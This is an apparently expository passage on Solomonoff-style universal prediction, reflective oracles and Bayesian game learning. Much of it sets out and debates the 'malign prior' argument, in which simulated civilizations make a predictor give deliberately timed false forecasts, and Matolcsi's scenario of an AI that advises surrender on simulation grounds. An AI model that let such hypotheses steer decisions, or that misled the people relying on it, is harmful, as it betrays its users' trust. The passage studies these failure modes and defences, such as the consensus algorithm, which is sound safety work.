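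The theorem also covers rules that give only a range for a probability, such as "this coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time". Such rules can't be hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. If the probability of heads always stays in this range, the reflective predictor's forecasts approach the range, even if the probability changes in a way that no program could compute. The expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the range is at most ½ · ln 2 · K plus a constant, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. M has the same bound when K is the number of bits needed to describe the whole source.

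Kusum also showed that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts close to 70%, for example, about 70% of them come true in the long run. In the diagonal sequence, the next symbol is always the one the predictor considers less likely. If the predictor kept giving some symbols a probability of 60% or more, none of those symbols would occur, and it would not be calibrated. Its forecasts must therefore approach 1/2, although the symbol it considers more likely still never occurs.

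Chiang and Wyeth, in a post updated in February 2026, describe a related advantage. A "sleeping expert" is a hypothesis that makes predictions only at certain times. Suppose a 30-bit program specifies when to switch between three experts, each 50 bits long. The reflective predictor's total log loss is then at most 180 bits plus a constant above the experts' combined loss, counting each expert's loss only when it makes predictions. Each expert can use the whole past, including the parts that other experts predicted. For M, they prove only a weaker result, for experts that are independent of one another. They have not proved that M fails with a finite number of switches, but the repeated-bits example suggests that it fails when the switching goes on forever.

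### Bayesian players who learn about each other

In a repeated game, a player can try to learn the other players' strategies from their moves. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually use. A prior with this property contains a "grain of truth".

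It is hard to find a large class of strategies that contains a best response to every prior over the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives a small example in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any prior over this class is also in the class. But if one adds the strategy of copying the other player's last move, the best response can fall outside it. The general difficulty is that a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers possible, and two players can't both be more powerful than each other.

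Reflective oracles remove this obstacle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable priors over the class. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. This includes games like matching pennies, where the equilibrium is random. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because Bayesian decision theory never requires a player to randomize.

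Bayesian players who don't know the rules of the game may explore too little, for the same reason as AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were the true one. The random choices lead to enough exploration. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. This result is consistent with the impossibility of strong optimality, because a player may still occasionally lose a lot of reward by exploring, with a probability that goes to zero.

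In these results, the oracle randomizes so that players can predict each other consistently, and the players randomize to explore. A player who used the same reflective oracle but always chose the Bayes-optimal action could still fail to learn the game, despite having correct beliefs about what is possible.

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct an agent that is uncertain about its own future behavior and learns to predict it from its past actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles for agents whose models of the world include the agents themselves.

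All these results rest on the strong assumption that every agent uses the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each has to choose a side. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, as is both keeping right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. The drivers avoid a collision because their shared oracle already determines which side they take. Their own reasoning doesn't explain why they should share an oracle that leads them both to keep left.

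Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computing time the approach's most serious limitation. Estimates of a reflective oracle improve, but nothing indicates how accurate they are, so Sterkenburg's objection to M applies here too. Any program that determines when to stop refining the estimates and outputs a forecast is an ordinary computable predictor, so another program can compute that forecast and do the opposite.

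## The argument that simulated worlds could steer a universal predictor

M's hypothesis class contains programs that simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds could contain intelligent beings who know about M. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could take control of M's predictions at moments that matter to the people relying on them. The LessWrong topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, collects posts that develop and dispute this idea. A prior is "malign" in this sense if it gives a lot of weight to hypotheses that predict well until a chosen moment and then make predictions designed to influence the predictor's users.

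In Christiano's example, people feed M a camera's record and use its forecasts to make economically important decisions. The intended hypothesis, the one they want M to find, describes the physical universe and locates the camera in it. A simulation hypothesis describes some other world, where agents simulate the camera's surroundings and output the simulated record. As long as the two hypotheses produce the same record, their relative weight depends only on the lengths of their programs.

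### The premises

Christiano's argument has four premises:

1. Some short programs run worlds in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents want to influence worlds other than their own.
3. They can work out where people rely on a universal prior for important decisions, and what data those people have given it.
4. They can make the program that runs their world print these data, and then print something else at a moment of their choosing.

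*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) estimates how short such a program could be using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. The shortest known version of the rules takes six bytes in one programming language. Xu counts this as about four bytes of information and adds eight for a starting pattern and two for a rule about which cell to read and when. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because it is only a guess that some eight-by-eight block of cells would eventually produce intelligent life. Evolution could take arbitrarily long, because M doesn't penalize long running times.

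The argument doesn't require most civilizations to be interested in other worlds. If one in a thousand would try to influence M, this adds only about ten bits to the hypothesis's description length. Those that try would do so to gain resources in the other world. In one of Xu's examples, the agents get people who are deciding what program to write and run next to write one that serves the agents' values.

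The agents also have an advantage over a predictor that tries to do well everywhere, since they can ignore any data that nobody uses for an important decision. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of M that favors the agents' world, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. By concentrating on these cases, the agents can give the relevant data a billion to a trillion times more weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. People in this debate call this the "anthropic update".

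The agents can't see what their world's program prints, so they would have to guess which places in their world a short program is likely to read, such as a cell that was on at the start, and take control of them. Xu points out that the program needs no extra code for deception, because it specifies only the world, and the agents come up with the plan themselves. This answers the objection that a predictor that eventually turns malign must have a longer program than one that stays accurate.

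Critics reply that agents inside a world can't tell how a program reads it, so they couldn't choose their output deliberately. Christiano answers that the agents only have to guess correctly for a small fraction of the possible programs. The programs that happen to read an ordinary camera are also a tiny fraction, and he thinks far more programs would read the output of a civilization that tries to be read.

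Another objection is that a program with no agents in it could concentrate on important decisions. It would benefit from the anthropic update and never turn malign. One critic guessed that such a program would take 30 bits, compared with 96 for all the steps the agents need. Christiano expects it to be much longer, because it would have to describe M in M's own programming language, and even simple languages are hard to describe within themselves. The critic thinks the agents would face the same difficulty. Both are relying on intuitions about program length.

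### Counting the bits

Xu compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for a world with agents to the information in the data, which would be at least a megabyte by the time anyone used M for an important decision. The difference leaves plenty of room for a complicated simulation hypothesis, but it doesn't show that such a hypothesis would outweigh the intended one. The intended hypothesis has to explain the same megabyte, so one has to compare the two programs directly.

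Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the world where people use the predictor Predictoria, and the world that tries to influence it Adversaria. Wyeth quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both worlds are deterministic and have the same laws of physics. The shortest program for the real Predictoria then has a length of about

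K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

where a pointer is a set of instructions that picks out one place in a world. For a simulation run in Adversaria, the length is about

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation | …)

The laws take equally long to describe in both cases. Adversaria's technology and plans add nothing to the description because they develop from its starting conditions. If the other terms are also about equal, a single simulation has roughly the same weight as the real planet. Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, in which case people in Predictoria should constantly expect departures from their ordinary physics. That conclusion also requires that civilizations like Predictoria's fairly often go on to run such simulations.

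A reply in the comments under Wyeth's post argues that a single simulation in an easily described place could have as much weight as a vast number elsewhere. Simulators who ran only one could put it in the place with the shortest description, and each further simulation would need a longer pointer. A trillion simulations would therefore not have a trillion times the weight of one.

Wyeth also considers an Adversaria with different laws of physics. The simulation hypothesis then has to describe Adversaria as well as Predictoria, but it needs fewer bits to locate the camera. The agents simulate only places where someone makes important decisions, whereas the intended hypothesis has to single out the camera among all the places in the universe, including the insides of stars and dust clouds. The invented numbers below illustrate the comparison. They leave out random events, because the number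 of bits needed to encode those may depend on the hypothesis class.

| Part of the description | Bits in the intended hypothesis | Bits in the simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaria and the place where its output appears | 0 | 120 |
| Adversaria's agents decide to try | 0 | 10 |
| Predictoria's laws and starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| The camera's place in Predictoria | 200 | 50 |
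| Total | 500 | 480 |

With these numbers, the simulation hypothesis has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the intended one. If Adversaria took 40 more bits to describe, the intended hypothesis would outweigh the simulation by the same factor.

Wyeth argues that the saving can't be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe Adversaria. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so anyone who has a description of that world can define intelligence in a few more bits, and the definition makes the camera easy to find. A program for the real Predictoria could include the same description and use it to find the camera. In the example, it would need 120 bits for Adversaria, 300 for Predictoria and 50 for the camera, plus some instructions for the search. That is close to the 480 bits of the simulation hypothesis, so the million-to-one advantage would mostly disappear.

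### What simulated agents can know about M

In a 2024 post, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that M is uncomputable, so agents in a computable world can't run it or simulate anyone who does. They could only simulate people who use a computable substitute.

This causes two problems for the agents. First, people choose practical predictors partly for speed, and a fast predictor would give little weight to a program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything useful. Second, if the substitute does run the program for the agents' world, the agents' simulation contains a copy of their world, which contains another simulation, and so on, with each level running more slowly than the one above it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' output, that moment is far in the agents' past, so they can no longer change what was read.

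Others replied that the agents could reason about the predictor without simulating it in full. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can play well with a very crude model of what the opponent will do many moves ahead. nostalgebraist agreed that approximations often work but doubted that this one would, because small errors could change the result completely when each level contains a rougher approximation of the next.

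Reflective oracles would let agents ask about a predictor that also contains their own world. But as in matching pennies, agents who always did the opposite of what the oracle predicted would get only a random answer. If they always did what it predicted, many answers would be consistent, and nothing would determine which one the oracle gave. One participant pointed out that the answer could still convey a lot of information. If only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. The participants agreed that they would need a formal model to settle the matter, and nobody had one.

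Uncomputability also makes it harder for several Adversarias to coordinate, since none can compute M to find out what the others will do. Without coordination, civilizations with opposing goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu thinks this needn't happen, because weight falls exponentially with complexity and a single simple world could have most of the influence on any given decision. Even if a hundred worlds were equally influential, their civilizations could each decide to act with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely interfere with one another.

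### Correct belief or attack

Before 2025, Wyeth had a different objection. If M is the right way to weigh evidence and it assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, its users should take that possibility seriously. If the simulators are likely to intervene, a forecast that accounts for this is correct, and nobody has attacked the predictor.

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes how a predictor could be honest and still harm its users. People deciding whether to go to war with an alien civilization or accept its demands ask a superintelligent AI which choice their president is more likely to approve of ten years later. Ordinary evidence favors war. But the AI reasons that simulations of such moments are easy to run and probably far outnumber the real ones. It also reasons that the simulators probably prefer the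 aliens' values and will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore answers that the president is more likely to approve of giving in.

This version doesn't need M, because the AI just counts simulations. In an infinite universe, counting fails because there are infinitely many real and simulated cases. The cases then need weights, which M assigns by the length of the description of each world and of the place within it. Matolcsi finds it natural to weight worlds this way but odd to weight places this way. It would mean, for example, that experiences near the hottest object in the universe count for more just because their location is easy to describe.

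Matolcsi gives two reasons people could reject the AI's advice even if its reasoning is sound. One is that the simulations that take the fewest resources to run contain only the AI and its observations. The AI can reasonably doubt that anyone else exists, but a farmer who loses everything when the aliens take over knows that he exists. From his point of view, it is much less likely that he is in a simulation built only to influence an AI.

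The other reason is that a decision usually matters far more in the real world than in a simulation. Suppose there is a 99% chance of being in a simulation, where giving in gains one unit of value, and a 1% chance of being in the real world, where it loses a million. On average, giving in loses almost 10,000 units, although it is the right choice 99% of the time. The mistake was to ask the AI which choice would probably look good without accounting for the stakes in each case.

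Some commenters under Wyeth's post think a better decision theory would solve the problem. They argue that simulators gain nothing by simulating an agent that would never do what they want. Others replied that an agent has to use its beliefs to work out what situation it is in. Malign hypotheses look to the agent like ordinary beliefs about the world, so it has no separate information that would give it a reason to ignore them.

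### Late starting times

Intelligent life takes a long time to evolve, so the program has to specify a late step at which to start reading Adversaria's output. Specifying an arbitrary step among the first 2^200 takes about 200 bits, which could cancel any advantage the simulation hypothesis has. Wyeth credits this objection to Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations.

Xu replies that some enormous numbers, such as 2^200, have very short descriptions, and agents who knew this could prepare their output for such a moment. Another suggestion is that the program could watch one place in Adversaria and start printing when a short trigger pattern appears there. The intended hypothesis also has to specify when the camera's record begins, so only the difference in description length matters.

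Wyeth doubts that simple solutions work. For example, a program could wait until it detects intelligent life, but it would need a built-in definition of intelligence. With such a definition, it would be simpler to point directly to the predictor in Predictoria and leave Adversaria out.

The agents also need an output channel they can control. A program that reads a cell of the Game of Life from the first step prints a long stretch of data before any agents exist. A program that reads a cell at every step may print data faster than the agents can compute what to send. Xu suggests that the agents could compute the whole message first and broadcast it later, or use the simplest channel they can control. A slower or later channel takes more bits to specify, but an ordinary camera also takes extra bits to specify.

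### When the intervention doesn't come

To influence anyone, a simulation hypothesis eventually has to predict something that the intended hypothesis does not. Each time the predicted event fails to occur, the simulation hypothesis loses weight. Suppose it starts with half the total weight and predicts a 10% chance of intervention at every important decision. After 50 decisions without an intervention, its weight has fallen to about 0.5%.

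Wyeth adds a counting argument. The program must specify when the intervention happens, so it is most likely to happen at moments with short descriptions. Fewer than 2^(k+1) moments have a description of at most k bits, so such moments become rare as time passes. People in Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that they are not in this kind of simulation. But the complexity of the current time grows very slowly, and fear of Adversaria could affect their decisions for many years, especially around important events.

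Dai thinks the simulators can avoid losing weight by stopping the simulation once the time for an intervention has passed, then using the same computers to start a new one from an untouched copy of Predictoria. But a program that points to the new simulation also has to print all the earlier data, so its weight was already part of M's total before the restart. The combined weight of the programs that fit the data never rises as more data arrive, and it falls whenever some of them predicted an intervention that didn't happen.

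The simulators can still keep the loss small by leaving ordinary decisions alone. If their hypothesis gives a total probability of 0.1% to all interventions before the most important decision and 50% to an intervention at that decision, it still has almost all its original weight when that decision comes. Threats can also stay credible longer than promises, as a commenter on Wyeth's post notes. A promised reward that doesn't arrive counts against the hypothesis, but if people obey a threat, they never find out whether the simulators would have carried it out.

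Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't rule out such a deviation, because it limits the predictor's total error but not when the errors happen, and a malign hypothesis might require only one badly wrong forecast.

### Why Wyeth changed position

In April 2025, Wyeth partly accepted Christiano's argument after conversations with Demski, Sam Eisenstat and other researchers. Wyeth changed position because M doesn't include the assumption that it will be run inside the world it predicts. Anyone who builds a predictor knows that it will be a physical device that gets its data from attached sensors. M's weights don't reflect this knowledge. Before any data arrive, they don't specially favor a camera connected to a computer over a point inside a star as the source of the data.

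The intended hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify something its users already know. The simulation hypothesis needs few of these bits, because Adversaria's agents care only about places where someone uses a predictor. The extra weight on simulations would then come from an assumption missing from M, and would not be a correct belief that the users should share. Wyeth and Hutter study related failures mathematically in a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

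In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy gives a similar diagnosis but thinks the problem extends well beyond M. She attributes it to three features: a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilizations simple universes produce, and "cartesianism". A cartesian agent's hypotheses are directly about its own observations, so each one needs a bridge rule that says how the world produces those observations. Malign hypotheses gain their advantage from having shorter bridge rules.

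Wyeth still has many doubts. Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care strongly about influencing worlds they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Predictoria would have to be computable and preferably simple, and its people would have to guess what Adversaria's inhabitants want. Even if all these conditions hold, the simulation hypothesis doesn't start with a large advantage, and it loses weight over time.

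Wyeth compares the argument to telling someone that they must have a conscious creator, because a conscious being is so unlikely to exist by chance, and that they had better do what this creator wants. Wyeth now thinks M would take such reasoning more seriously than a person should, but guesses that M is probably not malign "in practice". No machine in our universe can run M, and the argument may not apply to the approximations that a real machine would use. Kosoy disagrees, and expects the problem to threaten any sufficiently powerful cartesian AI, whether or not it uses anything like M.

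## Whether the hypothesis class changes the weight of simulations

In the comparison with invented numbers, the intended hypothesis takes 500 bits and the simulation hypothesis takes 480. These figures leave out random events, but a real camera's record contains a lot of noise. If the simulation hypothesis needed many more bits than the intended one to reproduce that noise, a predictor built from deterministic programs would have some protection against simulations.

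In an online discussion, one critic of Christiano's argument objected that the simulators' program must match the random events in our world, as well as describe the simulators' own world and a location in it. A defender replied that the intended hypothesis has to match the same events. A calculation from the definitions of the weights supports the defender on the number of bits, although the two hypotheses can require enormously different amounts of computing.

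### Three ways to reproduce the noise

Suppose the record contains n bits of noise that no program can predict. In its deterministic form, the intended hypothesis is a 500-bit program that reads these n bits from the input tape, so its weight is 2^(−(500+n)). In its stochastic form, it has a prior weight of 2^(−500) and gives the noise a probability of 2^(−n), so the product is also 2^(−(500+n)).

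The simulators could handle the noise in three ways.

If Adversaria's physics is noisy, with the noise coming from the input tape, its inhabitants can use random events in their world, such as radioactive decays, to set the random events in the simulation. A fraction 2^(−n) of all tapes produces the right noise, so the weight is 2^(−(480+n)). Most other random events in Adversaria don't reduce the weight, because they don't affect the record and M adds up the tapes that differ only in those events. If Adversaria is deterministic, like the Game of Life, the program could still let the tape set one cell at each step. That takes some extra bits to specify, and the inhabitants would have to find the cell.

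If nothing from the tape reaches Adversaria, its inhabitants can't generate noise that varies with the tape, but they can run one simulation for each of the 2^n possible noise sequences. The program then needs an n-bit pointer to the simulation with the right noise. The weight is again 2^(−(480+n)), not counting the instructions for using the pointer.

A stochastic hypothesis can receive the past symbols and print a probability for the next one. The program could write the real record into some place in Adversaria, where the inhabitants make a single simulation follow it and then announce their forecast. They can't predict the noise, so the best they can do is give each noisy bit a probability of 1/2. The likelihood of n noisy bits is then 2^(−n), and the total is the same as before.

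The table gives the figures for 1,000 bits of noise. The last column adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, as one of the speed priors does. All the figures leave out fixed overhead and the time needed to run a single history of each world.

| Hypothesis | World and camera's place | Noise | Total bits | Simulations of Predictoria | Total with time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
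| Simulation, tape bits passed through | 480 | 1,000 | 1,480 | 1 | 1,480 |
| Simulation, every possibility run | 480 | 1,000 | 1,480 | 2^1000 | 2,480 |
| Simulation, probabilities printed | 480 | 1,000 | 1,480 | 1 | 1,480 |

Without a time penalty, the noise adds the same amount to every total, so the simulation keeps its advantage of 2^20. The fixed overhead could easily exceed 20 bits, which would reverse the result, but the overhead doesn't grow with the noise.

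Wei Dai's accounting, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes, avoids the problem by assuming that both worlds are deterministic and "nonbranching". In a branching world, every possible outcome of a random event occurs in some branch, so even the intended hypothesis needs n bits to select the right branch.

A trillion is about 2^40, so with noisy data Dai's trillion simulations could cover every outcome of only about 40 coin flips. Suppose the simulators choose the noise for each simulation at random. A pointer to one simulation takes 40 bits, so a simulation that matched the record would have a weight of 2^(−520). But the chance that any of them matches is about 2^(40−n). The average weight is still 2^(−(480+n)), but for almost every possible record the actual weight is zero.

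### When computing has a cost

M ignores running time, so it doesn't penalize a program for running 2^n simulations, but the inhabitants still need the resources to run them. With only 300 bits of noise, they would need about 2 × 10^90 simulations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They could therefore run every possibility only if their world had vastly more resources than ours.

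A time penalty would count the noise twice, once in the pointer and once in the running time. In the table, this turns the simulation's advantage of 2^20 into a disadvantage of 2^980. But the penalty has this effect only if Adversaria's inhabitants have no access to the tape. If programs in a deterministic class can pass tape bits into the simulated world, the simulators can use a method that needs only one simulation, as they can with a stochastic class.

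Printing probabilities can also take more computation than the table indicates. Some random events in Predictoria may leave no trace in the record until much later. To give the correct probability, the inhabitants would have to average over all the hidden histories that fit the record, and 40 hidden bits could require a trillion simulations. When tape bits pass through instead, each tape also determines the hidden events, and M averages over the tapes. The intended hypothesis needs the same extra computation if it has to print probabilities, so this need not favor either side.

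Shortcuts might help the simulation, because its inhabitants can invent faster ways to approximate Predictoria without lengthening the program, whereas the intended hypothesis has to contain any shortcuts it uses. But the simulation's program has to run Adversaria until intelligent life evolves. If this takes 2^150 steps, the time penalty for those steps alone is 150 bits.

A strict time limit could exclude both hypotheses. In the comments under Wyeth's post, one participant proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time. The predictor's total error would still be bounded relative to any program within those limits. Another participant answered that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation. The predictor might then settle on a short program that does induction efficiently and has goals of its own,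 and the error bound would not prevent a few well-timed false predictions.

A limit on length can favor the simulation for a short time. Suppose the limit is 1,000 bits and includes everything the program reads. The intended hypothesis has room for 500 bits of noise, and the simulation has room for 520. From the 501st noisy bit through the 520th, only the simulation still fits the data within the limit. If the limit applies only to the code, both hypotheses remain.

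### An unknown moment of intervention

The simulators' plans can be uncertain even if their world is deterministic. Wyeth observes that a mixture of deterministic hypotheses about which simulation people are in can be viewed as a single stochastic hypothesis in which the physics is fixed but the moment of intervention is unknown.

Suppose there are eight important decisions, and each of eight deterministic hypotheses predicts an intervention at a different one. Together they start with the same weight as the intended hypothesis, divided equally among them. After five decisions without an intervention, the data have eliminated five of the eight, and the group has 3/8 of its original weight.

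The stochastic version gives an intervention a probability of 1/8 at the first decision, 1/7 at the second if nothing has happened, and so on. Its probability for five uneventful decisions is

7/8 · 6/7 · 5/6 · 4/5 · 3/4 = 3/8

In both versions, the simulation now has 3/11 of the total weight, and the probability of an intervention at the sixth decision is 1/11. A group of hypotheses that are eliminated one at a time loses weight no faster than a single stochastic hypothesis does through reweighting.

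The rate of decay depends on how the weight is divided among the moments. If moment t has a share proportional to 2^(−K(t)), the total weight remaining after a given time goes to zero more slowly than any computable rate, because later moments include enormous numbers with short descriptions, such as 10^(10^10).

To see why, take any computable rate that falls to zero, and let t_k be the first moment when it is below 2^(−k). A program can compute t_k from k, so K(t_k) is at most about 2 log₂ k plus a constant. The share of t_k is therefore at least about 1/k², up to a constant factor. Just before t_k, the group still has at least this much weight, even though the computable rate is already below 2^(−(k−1)). This is an exact form of Wyeth's remark that the decay may be too slow to help for many years.

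A stochastic hypothesis can keep much of its weight forever by assigning interventions lower and lower probability. Suppose the probability of an intervention at decision k is 1/(k+1)², given that none has happened before. After 50 uneventful decisions, the hypothesis still has about 51% of its original weight, and it never falls below 50%. But the probability it assigns to an intervention ever happening is by then only 1 in 52, and after 998 uneventful decisions it is 1 in 1,000.

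In the deterministic version, half of the group's weight belongs to a hypothesis in which the simulators never intervene. This hypothesis always predicts the same data as the intended one, so it is harmless, and no observation can lower its weight relative to the intended one. A simulation hypothesis can therefore keep a high weight without posing much danger.

### The dispute over constants

Hutter describes the constant factor between M and the mixture of stochastic hypotheses as "irrelevant". But when an intended hypothesis and a simulation have made the same predictions so far, this factor can still determine which gets more weight.

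Two mixtures might each contain only the intended hypothesis and a simulation. The first gives the simulation 1,024 times as much weight as the intended hypothesis, and the second reverses that ratio. Each gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the other gives it, so they are equivalent up to a constant factor. But if the simulation now predicts an event that the intended hypothesis rules out, the first mixture gives the event a probability of 99.9%, and the second gives it 0.1%.

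In another online discussion, a critic and a defender of the malign prior argument disagreed about the size of such constants. The critic thought that if a string is unusually useful to predict, there must be a simple reason, which should lead to a short program for the string that involves no agents. The defender answered that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler. If one string in a quadrillion matters, the anthropic update is worth about 50 bits. The defender agreed that the question depends entirely on the constants, and specifically on the fewest bits needed to pick out important strings.

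Another critic's example shows how easily 50 bits could be lost. Take a machine with ten internal states, an input tape and two work tapes, all using two symbols. It needs 80 output instructions, one for each combination of a state and three symbols. If each instruction can print 0, print 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possible sets of instructions, or about 2^127. The inhabitants of a world on the work tapes would need about 127 bits to guess the right set exactly. They would need fewer bits if they prepared messages for many sets at once, but neither side had a way to count the sets that would work.

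The choice between deterministic and stochastic hypotheses doesn't settle these questions, because Wood and colleagues proved that switching between them need not change any forecast. The constants change if one also changes the programming language or assigns the weights by a different rule.

### The choice of universal machine

A lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much freedom this leaves. Combining any universal mixture whose weights can be approximated from below with any single hypothesis in the class gives another universal mixture. The proportions can be any rational numbers, as long as the original mixture keeps a positive share.

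For example, a new mixture could give 99% of its weight to a simulation hypothesis and 1% to the old mixture. By Wood and colleagues' theorem, the new mixture is also the M of some universal machine. Its total log loss on any sequence exceeds the old mixture's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. We therefore can't conclude that M is safe from its universality alone. One could instead give 99% to the intended hypothesis, but only if one already knew what it was.

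Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that priors based on different universal machines converge as data accumulate. This convergence helps little when the intended and simulation hypotheses predict the same data until the intervention. Their relative weight stays at the value set by the choice of universal machine, and the first observation that could change it may come after the harmful decision.

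Using a natural machine may not avoid the problem. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests that people will probably choose a machine that looks simple in their own universe, and that some simpler universes may have short programs on that machine. Civilizations in those universes could work out who had chosen a machine that favors their universe, and concentrate on influencing those people.

An agent that acts can be even more sensitive to the choice of machine. The guarantees for prediction still hold after a change of machine, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no comparable result for AIXI. Their "dogmatic prior", for example, can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. The prior gives a high probability to a world where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever.

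Suppose this world has 99% of the weight and otherwise behaves like the rest of the mixture. If rewards are between 0 and 1, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects more than that from obeying. A simulation hypothesis in which the simulators punish disobedience would work the same way, since an agent that obeys never tests the threat.

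Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. If the agent lives for m steps and chooses between two actions at each step, every program on this machine must begin with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine reverses one of the agent's actions before the environment receives it. When the agent averages over all settings of these bits, its actions make no difference to what it expects to see. The machine is universal, but Leike and Hutter call it unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The example still shows that a universal class of deterministic programs doesn't guarantee sensible behavior.

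### A share of the forecast or all of it

In a Bayesian mixture, a simulation hypothesis affects the forecast in proportion to its weight. Under MDL, a single simulation hypothesis either determines the whole forecast or has no effect on it. The table compares the two methods for one simulation hypothesis and one intended hypothesis that fit the data equally well.

| Length of the simulation hypothesis | Its share in a mixture | Its share under MDL |
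|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer than the intended one | About 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 bit longer | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 bit shorter | 2/3 | 100% |
| 20 bits shorter | About 99.9999% | 100% |

MDL does better than a mixture when the intended hypothesis is slightly shorter than the malign simulation, because the mixture would still give the simulation a third of the weight, which could change a decision. When the simulation is slightly shorter, MDL outputs the simulation's false forecast with full confidence. The mixture would still give the intended hypothesis a third of the weight, and users might notice from its less certain forecast that something was wrong.

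The methods also differ when there are many simulation hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000, each five bits longer than the intended hypothesis. Each has 1/32 of the intended hypothesis's weight, but together they have about 31 times its weight, or 97% of the total. If they all predict the same intervention, the mixture predicts it too, while MDL selects the intended hypothesis.

Here the hypothesis class can determine what MDL selects. Suppose Adversaria runs 1,024 simulations that have all matched the data so far but will intervene at different moments. A program needs ten bits to specify one of them from the start. If the program's total length is 505 bits, MDL prefers the 500-bit intended hypothesis.

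A stochastic hypothesis can instead give each of the 1,024 simulations an equal chance of being the right one. It doesn't need the ten bits that specify a single simulation, and it loses no likelihood because every simulation fits the data. If the instruction to treat them equally takes two bits, the total is 497 bits, and MDL selects this hypothesis. Leaving the camera's location unspecified would not help the intended hypothesis in the same way, because most other locations in Predictoria would not have produced the same record.

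A deterministic program with an input tape can save almost as many bits by waiting until the simulations begin to print different symbols before it reads the bits that select one. Until then, the shortest program for the data doesn't include those bits. The deterministic class keeps the ten-bit protection only if each program has to fix its whole future output in advance.

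## Safety guarantees from disagreement between hypotheses

Solomonoff's limit on total error still allows about 173 completely wrong predictions for a source that takes 500 bits to describe, ignoring the constant. Suppose M makes a billion predictions, of which 173 are completely wrong and 100 affect important decisions. If the errors fell at random, the chance that any of them affected an important decision would be about one in 58,000. But a malign hypothesis could deliberately place its errors on those 100 predictions and spoil every important decision. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) therefore distinguishes trusting a prior to predict well from trusting it as a basis for decisions.

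One response is to have the predictor ask a person, instead of predicting, when hypotheses that fit the past disagree about what comes next. Demski calls this the "consensus algorithm". As long as the intended hypothesis is among those the predictor consults, a malign hypothesis can't cause a false prediction, because the predictor asks the person whenever the two disagree. The number of questions the person has to answer depends on whether the hypotheses are deterministic or stochastic.

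### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies the idea to a program that learns to imitate a particular person, the demonstrator. The program's hypotheses are policies, which give a probability to each possible action after any history. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. The paper drops this assumption, so a mistake made while learning can have permanent effects.

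At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the policies by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives it.
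4. It chooses an action with these probabilities. They usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has to decide whether to send an email or wait, α is 0.02, and there are four policies:

| Policy | Weight | Weight divided by the combined weight down to this rank | Probability of sending | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
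| A | 70% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 25% | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 4% | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 1% | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

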